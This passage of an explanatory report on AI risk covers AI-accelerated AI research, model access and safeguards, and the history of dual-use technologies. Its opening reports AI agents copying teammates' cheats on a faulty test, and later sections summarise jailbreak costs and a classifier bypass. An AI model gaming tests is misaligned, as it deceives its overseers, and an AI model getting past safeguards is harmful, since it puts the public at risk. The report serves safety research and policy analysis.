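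One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never joined in, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Resistance may therefore vary with the model and the setting, so developers who plan to use agents in teams would have to test them in teams.

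## AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback can spread cheating through a network of agents, and it could also make AI more capable. AI companies use their current models to write code, run experiments and fix errors when developing the next ones. If better models speed up this work, each improvement helps produce the next. Researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement* and a runaway version of it an *intelligence explosion*.

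AI that speeds up AI research would make models reach a given capability sooner, without changing how much harm a model of that capability can do. Suppose one harm becomes possible 14 points above today's best model on Epoch AI's index, and another at 28 points above. At 14 points a year, the first is one year away and the second two. If the pace doubled, they would be six months and one year away. Every risk that depends on capability would arrive sooner, but defenses such as replacing a cryptographic algorithm or distributing a vaccine might not speed up as much.

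### Adding up the gains

Suppose a discovery improves AI models by an amount $g$, and the better models help researchers find a further gain $k$ times as large. That gain leads to another, again $k$ times as large, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total is

$$g + kg + k^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-k}$$

The table gives totals as multiples of the first gain.

| $k$ | First 5 gains | First 50 gains | All gains |
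|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 5.1 | 64.5 | No limit |

An increase in $k$ raises the eventual total far more when $k$ is already close to 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.59 raises the total from 2 to 2.4, but going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it from 10 to 100.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* draws a comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, where $k$ is the number of further neutrons that each neutron produces and the critical point is a $k$ of 1. The first column of totals shows why people might not see that point coming. After five gains, the total is 4.1 times the first gain for a process that will level off at 10 times, and 5.1 times for one that will grow without limit. Growth without limit can still be slow. With $k$ at 1.01, the first 50 gains would take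 25 years if each took six months, but less than a year if each took a week.

### Limits that neutrons do not face

AI research differs from a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons multiply within a tiny fraction of a second and one fission does not make the next much harder. AI researchers use up the easy ideas first, so later ones are harder to find. They also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes time and computing power.

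A simple formula, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, captures the second of these limits:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for research. If AI doubles the labour but computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46 per cent. With ten times the labour, progress is about 3.5 times as fast.

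Whether the feedback sustains itself then depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI ability also doubles research labour, while computing power stays the same. If each doubling requires 1.46 times as much research as the last, progress continues at a steady pace, which corresponds to a $k$ of 1. If each requires twice as much, each takes 37 per cent longer than the one before and the feedback fades. If each requires 1.3 times as much, each takes 11 per cent less time than the one before.

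Human work can also limit the speedup. If people still have to do a tenth of the research at their old speed, research as a whole cannot go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. If AI later took over most of that tenth, the limit would rise abruptly.

So the comparison is a poor guide to how fast AI would improve, or for how long. It is more useful for showing that a small change in $k$ can have a large effect. The feedback could be dangerous without continuing forever. A nuclear explosion stops when the uranium blows apart, but by then it has released enormous energy.

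### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

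Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

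Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redactions matter especially for feedback. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has little evidence for this finding beyond METR's statement.

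METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, that would mean Anthropic would have been improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and calculates that accounting for this cuts AI's share to less than half. Without AI's help, the pace would then have been more than 1.5 times as fast as before.

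If Tadepalli is right, the feedback is weaker than the doubled pace suggests, because better models don't directly give a company the extra computers it needs. They may bring in the money to buy them, but that feedback is slower. However, Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and METR did not verify how the company allocated its computing power.

### How much faster the researchers work

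Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because training compute also contributes and AI assistance does not directly increase it. If better methods supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, they would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a similar estimate but widens it to between 2 and 3 times. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas faster, so Cotra tentatively puts today's labour speed-up at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

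Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers must work to double the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would need to work only about 5 times as fast, and argues that the 40-fold speed-up implied by Anthropic's estimate would much more than double progress. If researchers now work 12 times as fast, they are well above Redwood Research's threshold but far below Anthropic's.

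A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with another METR finding, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models. If that work had stayed at human speed, research overall could be ten times faster only if that work made up at most a tenth of what researchers used to do. However, AI may speed up work that it cannot do alone, and Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon contribute independently.

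### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

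Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, seemed to give a different account a month later. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is much weaker than AI improving itself without people.

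The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without help, and AI might help just enough to keep it steady. AI would then be a major factor in recent gains even though progress had not sped up. A company's rate of progress therefore can't show how much that progress depends on AI unless we also know how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

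### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when AI could plausibly be the cause.

In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic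 risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold of 2.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, since expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold.

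The feedback doesn't change abruptly at a factor of 2, and a company at 1.97 is in practically the same position as one at 2.03. Basing the threshold on expectations lets the company act before the acceleration happens, but an outsider then has to judge a forecast made largely from private data.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Cotra thinks METR's report suggests that superintelligence will arrive much earlier than most outside researchers had projected. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives less than a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz finds this alarming and sees no clear bottleneck, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

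In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is evidence about reasoning, but a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for a training run, so it is weaker evidence about AI research, which depends on experiments.

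The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

These forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because they concern different events. AI could match the best AI researchers in 2028 without setting off an explosion, if a shortage of computing power limited further progress. Even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gives a one in five chance within about two years, which is a large risk for an event that would make every other danger arrive sooner.

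### How close the critical point is

A doubled pace is compatible with very different values of $k$. If $k$ is 0.5, the total eventually levels off at twice the first gain. If $k$ is 1, it reaches that level after only two gains and keeps rising. If $k$ is 0.9, it reaches 2.7 times the first gain after three. All three totals lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement cannot distinguish feedback that has nearly finished from feedback that has barely begun.

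Repeated measurements would be more informative, because the speed-up should level off if $k$ is well below 1. But they would have to be more precise than the current ones, and that may be getting harder. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Well-specified tasks also leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which experiment is worth running.

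Even an exact figure for the past year might not hold for the next. $k$ could rise quickly if AI took over the parts of research that still need people, or fall if ideas became much harder to find. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It describes public evidence as depending almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

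Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A limit on pretraining loss would not be enough to prevent it, since companies can also improve models through later training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Data on computing power could directly test Tadepalli's explanation, and data on AI's share of research could show whether the work that still needs people is shrinking.

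## Access, safeguards and defence

Faster AI research would lead to dangerous abilities sooner, but the harm they do also depends on who can use them and how well other people can defend themselves. A model that is almost harmless while it stays inside a company may be dangerous once anyone can download it for free. Harm can fall as models improve if developers guard the better models more closely or if defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

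### The exposure multiplier

Anterola and colleagues apply their exposure multiplier, $s_r$, as follows:

$$E[H_r] = s_r \times E[H_{\text{public}}]$$

Here $E[H_{\text{public}}]$ is the yearly harm that AI would add if anyone could use the model through a company's servers, and $r$ is how the developer actually releases it. The table gives their figures for hacking with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

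| Release | Multiplier | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multipliers are the researchers' own assumptions. Nobody has measured them, and the dollar figures also leave out any benefit to defenders.

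Two rows have a range because the multiplier depends on the attacker. Unskilled criminals rarely pass identity checks, so vetting cuts their multiplier to 0.001. With public access they would add $26.4 billion of harm a year, which vetting reduces to about $26 million. Vetting is least effective against states, which can do the most damage with each success. They can pose as legitimate customers, so their multiplier falls only to 0.09.

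In these estimates, access matters much more than capability. With public access, a model at the level of GPT-5.5 would add about $55.9 billion a year in harm, and the more capable Mythos Preview would add 21 per cent more. But if the developer gave Mythos Preview only to vetted users, it would add less than 1 per cent of the harm of the weaker, public model, so harm would fall steeply between the two models even as capability rose.

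Anterola and colleagues break the multiplier down further:

$$s = A \times C \times T \times D + L$$

$A$ is how easily attackers get access, $C$ is how much of the model's capability they can use, $T$ is how much they can use it, $D$ is the chance that monitoring misses them, and $L$ is leakage, such as theft of the model. Modest safeguards can have a large combined effect, because halving each of the first four terms cuts their product to a sixteenth. However, the multiplier can't fall below $L$. By the researchers' central figures, it has to be about 0.015 or lower to keep added harm below $1 billion a year, so leakage of 0.02 would be too much even if every other safeguard were perfect.

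### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic changed who could use its strongest models several times in 2026. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company did this because the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. General release would need highly robust safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet built them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

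The general release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the new model, Claude Fable 5, as more capable than all of Anthropic's earlier releases. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Vetted cyberdefenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

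In tests where nobody tried to bypass the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks. The release therefore gave the public a large gain in general capability but, as long as the safeguards held, little or no gain in hacking or biology. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be the same on a capability index, although they differ greatly in what a criminal could do with them.

The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the American government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Within about three weeks, access went from vetted users to the public, to nobody, and back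 to the public, while the underlying model stayed the same.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could produce the results in the Amazon report, so the failure gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Stricter safeguards therefore hinder some defensive work, because they block some people who are repairing software.

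Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating such failures by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. One example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A failure that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have rated as severe, but the same failure today would rate as zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. A zero means only that the model adds nothing new. Total harm from an ability may still be high if every attacker already has it.

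### Are more capable models better guarded?

AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way past a model's safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, it took them 10 minutes with one leading model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. They still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

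That increase does not mean that greater capability itself makes models harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort each company puts into its defences. This is consistent with the strongest safeguards' use of classifiers, which companies have to build and maintain separately from the model.

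More recent results also vary by developer. In November 2026, Gray Swan published how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeded in its tests.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Three models are too few to show a trend. The same month, Gray Swan ran a public contest that ranked 24 models. Attempts to break them succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent of the time against the least resistant, a 38-fold difference.

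A low failure rate gives less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once 77 per cent of the time against a model with a 2.9 per cent failure rate, and 96 per cent of the time against one with a 6.2 per cent rate. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices the first few can close the account, so catching repeated attempts may matter as much as refusing each one. Even a successful attempt produces only an answer, and turning that into a weapon would take much more work.

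Attackers can choose which model to use, so average protection matters less than the weakest protection on a sufficiently capable model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. Two of them, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack in the tests, and finding a jailbreak for either would probably cost more than $14,000. Finding one for either of the other two cost less than $300.

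Suppose the best model scores 160 on a capability index and its safeguards cost $14,000 to break, while another company's model scores 155 and its safeguards cost $300 to break. An attacker with $1,000 will use the second model. The first company's safeguards then reduce the capability available to the attacker by 5 points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. The reduction would be much larger if the second company's safeguards were as expensive to break.

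Safeguards can also change without a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards differed from day to day, which suggests that companies keep adjusting the safeguards. A single test result therefore goes out of date quickly. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

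Not every developer is improving. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that on one set of harmful chemistry requests, only 30 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the requests, 25 per cent refused fewer than 40 per cent, and refusal rates had barely risen from year to year. Some companies add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, so among their models protection may rise with capability. But that link comes from company policy, so it need not hold for a competitor without such a policy.

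### When a capability becomes free to download

Safeguards are least effective for open-weight models. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies it no longer controls. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in a day.

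In late 2025 AISI put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure comes from an index of benchmarks, which makers of open models may tune for, and the eight-month figure comes from METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that open models may also struggle more with long tasks. If so, the eight-month lag is probably the better guide to harms that require long chains of actions. In summer 2026 AISI estimated that the lag for hacking was four to seven months.

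This lag can produce a jump in harm with no advance at the frontier. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, if hacking ability at the level of Mythos Preview went from vetted users to open weights, the added harm would rise from $0.32 billion to $135.8 billion a year, more than 400-fold. If the public already had that ability with safety filters, the move to open weights would raise the added harm only about 3.5-fold. Restricting a model therefore makes the later jump larger, although it prevents harm in the meantime and gives defenders time to prepare.

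The delay is hard to extend indefinitely. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $360 million of computing to train today would take $60 million in a year and $10 million in two, even if computers got no cheaper. Many more organisations could afford $10 million, and the delay would end if any one of them published the weights.

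AISI calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer". It starts when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability, and ends when malicious people can use it in practice. Whether the buffer is long enough depends on what defenders have to do. Four to seven months is plenty of time to install a software update, but the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are harder to fix. If open models could repeat those discoveries after the usual lag for hacking capabilities, the buffer would end between April and July 2027, when even the two companies might only just have replaced their own cryptography. Keeping the companies' methods secret may lengthen the buffer.

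Defenders get the full buffer only if someone tells them about a new capability right away. If a company kept one secret for three months, a seven-month buffer would shrink to four months for everyone outside the company.

### When attack and defence both improve

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this tends to help attackers if both sides were investing little and defenders if both were already investing a lot. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this argument to AI and hacking.

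A simple model of software flaws shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw that he has found and the defender has not repaired. If each side finds any given flaw with probability $p$, and the defender repairs a share $r$ of the flaws she finds, the expected number of usable flaws is

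$$200 \times p \times (1 - rp)$$

In the first column of results, the defender repairs everything she finds, and in the second she repairs half of it. In the last column, she again repairs everything she finds, but her search stays at 10 per cent while the attacker's improves.

| Chance of finding each flaw | All repaired | Half repaired | Defender stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 19 | 18 |
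| 50% | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| 90% | 18 | 99 | 162 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 178 |

When the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the number of usable flaws nearly triples as AI improves, then falls almost to zero. At first, most of the flaws the attacker finds are new to the defender, but later the defender has already found and repaired nearly all of them. Harm in this case rises and then falls, even though both sides are far more capable at the end than at the start.

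If she repairs only half of the flaws she finds, the fall never happens, however much searching improves, because repair is the bottleneck. Real software currently looks closer to this column, because few of the flaws on Anthropic's public list have been marked as fixed. AI could also help write and test repairs, which would move the result towards the first column. However, the model leaves out new flaws, which companies may keep adding as they use AI to write more software.

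The last column represents organisations that do not keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the favourable result assumes companies will invest in defence. Leading technology firms are willing to invest, but many others are not at the frontier of security. The same advance in AI could therefore reduce successful attacks on large firms while increasing them on hospitals, schools and small businesses that are slow to update their systems.

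Faster repair helps even when it cannot stop attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which a defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and responding to attacks, and an attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks were very cheap, the defender did best by spending all the extra money on response. This cut the expected time that systems stayed compromised by 62 per cent and the defender's total costs by 38 per cent, compared with improving only the search for flaws. When attacks were expensive enough, basic defences deterred them and no extra spending was worthwhile. Quick recovery should therefore become more valuable if AI makes attacks cheaper.

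*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) offers a way to measure which side benefits more from additional AI:

$$R = \frac{\partial q / \partial a}{-\,\partial q / \partial d}$$

Here $q$ is how insecure a system is, $a$ is the attacker's investment in AI and $d$ is the defender's. An $R$ of 2 means that a little more offensive AI adds twice as much insecurity as the same amount of defensive AI removes. The ratio has two parts, because offensive AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second part is zero until the defender starts to use AI, and then adds to the attacker's advantage. This complicates the hope that defenders will benefit once both sides invest heavily, because defenders may come to depend on tools that attackers are learning to defeat.

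A well-protected bank and a poorly protected school could have the same $R$, so the ratio does not show how much danger either one faces. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean relative spending, the extent of damage, the difficulty of attacking and several other things. It also argues that deciding which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to shift it towards defence in either case.

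### Why pathogens are harder to defend against

The reversal in the first column depends on two features of software. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once someone has repaired one, everyone can copy the repair at almost no cost. Neither applies well to disease. Scientists cannot find and remove every weakness in the human body, and a vaccine has to reach people one at a time.

Delay also increases the damage from an outbreak. If infections doubled every week, a response that took effect after ten weeks instead of four would face 64 times as many infections. AI might speed up vaccine design, but if design took up a quarter of the time before then, even instant design would shorten that time by only a quarter.

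Having a better model than the attacker may not be enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that a very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The paper adds that defenders' lead shrinks if a field approaches a performance ceiling, because weaker models catch up. The outcome then depends on whether the field favours attack or defence, and the paper describes biotechnology as especially favouring attack.

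The reversal that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe might therefore come very late in biology, or not at all, which makes controlling access more important there than in hacking. Companies' priorities broadly match this. AISI found that biological misuse was among the areas they guarded most heavily, and that safeguards in other areas were often much easier to get past. But those safeguards protect only the models that companies keep on their own servers. An open-weight model with the same biological ability would end the buffer in biology, where defenders need it most.

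## Earlier dual-use technologies

Access and defence also affected how much harm came from technologies much older than language models. Nuclear physics, microbiology, software and explosives are all *dual-use*, meaning people can use the same knowledge or product for peaceful or violent ends. Some of these technologies led to more attempts to do harm, while others increased the damage from each successful attempt. Some of the largest rises in harm came when the technology itself had hardly improved.

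### Nuclear weapons

In 1940, the best explosive was less than twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945, and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. Earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT to nearly twice its power, or about 500 years per doubling. At that pace, the 11 further doublings needed to reach 4,500 times would have taken about 5,600 years. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, from Grace's research group AI Impacts, fits the trend more carefully and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

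Explosive power per ton of bomb jumped in 1945, but explosive power per dollar probably did not. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if one divides the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, the American programme that developed the bombs, among the nine built by 1946. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, partly because the TNT figure excludes the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts. Nuclear weapons did greatly increase the destructive power one aircraft could carry. A bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT releases as much energy as the loads of 2,000 aircraft carrying 10 tons of TNT each.

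The jump was large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Its timing also depended on money. From about 1939, physicists mostly came to believe that nuclear weapons were plausible, and within a few years the United States had spent the equivalent of roughly 1 per cent of its 1943 GDP on them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a jump may have encouraged the spending, since there was little point in spending small amounts every year on a project that would plainly need an enormous sum.

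About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. A commenter on the forum post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that this industrial work was a large part of the progress, so physics alone doesn't explain why it was sudden. The need for this work is the main reason nuclear weapons have stayed with governments. Nine states have them today, and no terrorist group has built one.

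Actual harm followed a very different path from potential harm. The United States used two nuclear weapons in August 1945, and nobody has used one in war since, although the power of the strongest explosive rose another thousandfold by 1960. Anyone who judged the danger by deaths alone would have wrongly concluded that it ended in 1945.

### How common such jumps are

To find out whether nuclear weapons were unusual, AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) calls a jump large if one event brought more than a century of progress on the earlier trend, and robust if that trend was clear enough to leave little doubt about the jump. Ten events met both conditions. About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large and robust jump, and 53 per cent had at least one jump when smaller and less certain ones are counted.

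These percentages are upper limits for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends partly because they seemed likely to have jumped. The trends also cover very long periods, with an average of about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1 per cent chance in any given decade, though most of the jumps came after 1800. The two AI trends in the study had no substantial jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

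Four of the ten events set records for the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and two of them show how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes grew faster from 1903 onwards, but their speed did not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. If the first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Long-range missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, when they cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

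In both cases range was the bottleneck, while speed had already been improving. Grace points out that anyone following rockets separately could plausibly have predicted the second jump, because a rocket's range depends on its speed. Scores on the separate steps of an attack could give similar warning of jumps in potential harm from AI.

Other jumps depended on what people wanted. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air; the previous known record was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but it was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Some celebrated inventions produced no jump in the outcome that mattered. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use.

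Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the power of explosives doubled about every 18 months between 1945 and 1960. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden gain in a dangerous ability is a reason to expect further fast gains.

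### Aum Shinrikyo

Chemical and biological weapons take much less industry to make than nuclear weapons, so the need for materials and factories is less of an obstacle to a small group. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world, made the most extensive known attempt by such a group to develop them. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes and that the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology.

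The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to cause mass deaths with biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. But CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill. That was still a tiny fraction of the deaths the cult wanted.

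In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) investigated the reasons by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders of the cult. Their main findings, reproduced by Wittes (2011) in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, concern organisation as much as science. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it secret but meant that they could not draw on people with better skills. The hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes, but then left them in the hands of people with poor judgement. Some leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder. Although the police were remarkably lax, the cult shut down work even when it only expected a raid.

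Danzig and colleagues think chemical weapons are likely to be more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, partly because trained people could rely much more on written procedures in chemistry. Biology demanded a practical feel for handling living organisms, which the head of the programme lacked for the organisms he was working with.

Bleek argues that if the cult had overcome the obstacle that stopped its biological programme, several others would probably have stopped it anyway. If so, help with one step would have made little difference. But he also thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, so a more competent group with similar resources might get further.

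The cult's history also shows how poorly past harm can predict future harm. Its mass attacks killed nobody until 1994, but it had been attempting them since 1990 and kept going despite failures and accidents. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues therefore treat failures as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed. The equivalent for AI misuse would be to investigate failed attempts as seriously as successful ones.

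### State programmes and practical knowledge

Governments have far more money and staff than any cult, yet they also found biological weapons difficult to develop. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) compares the programmes of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She concludes that such work is slow and expensive, and rarely achieves the expected results however much a country invests.

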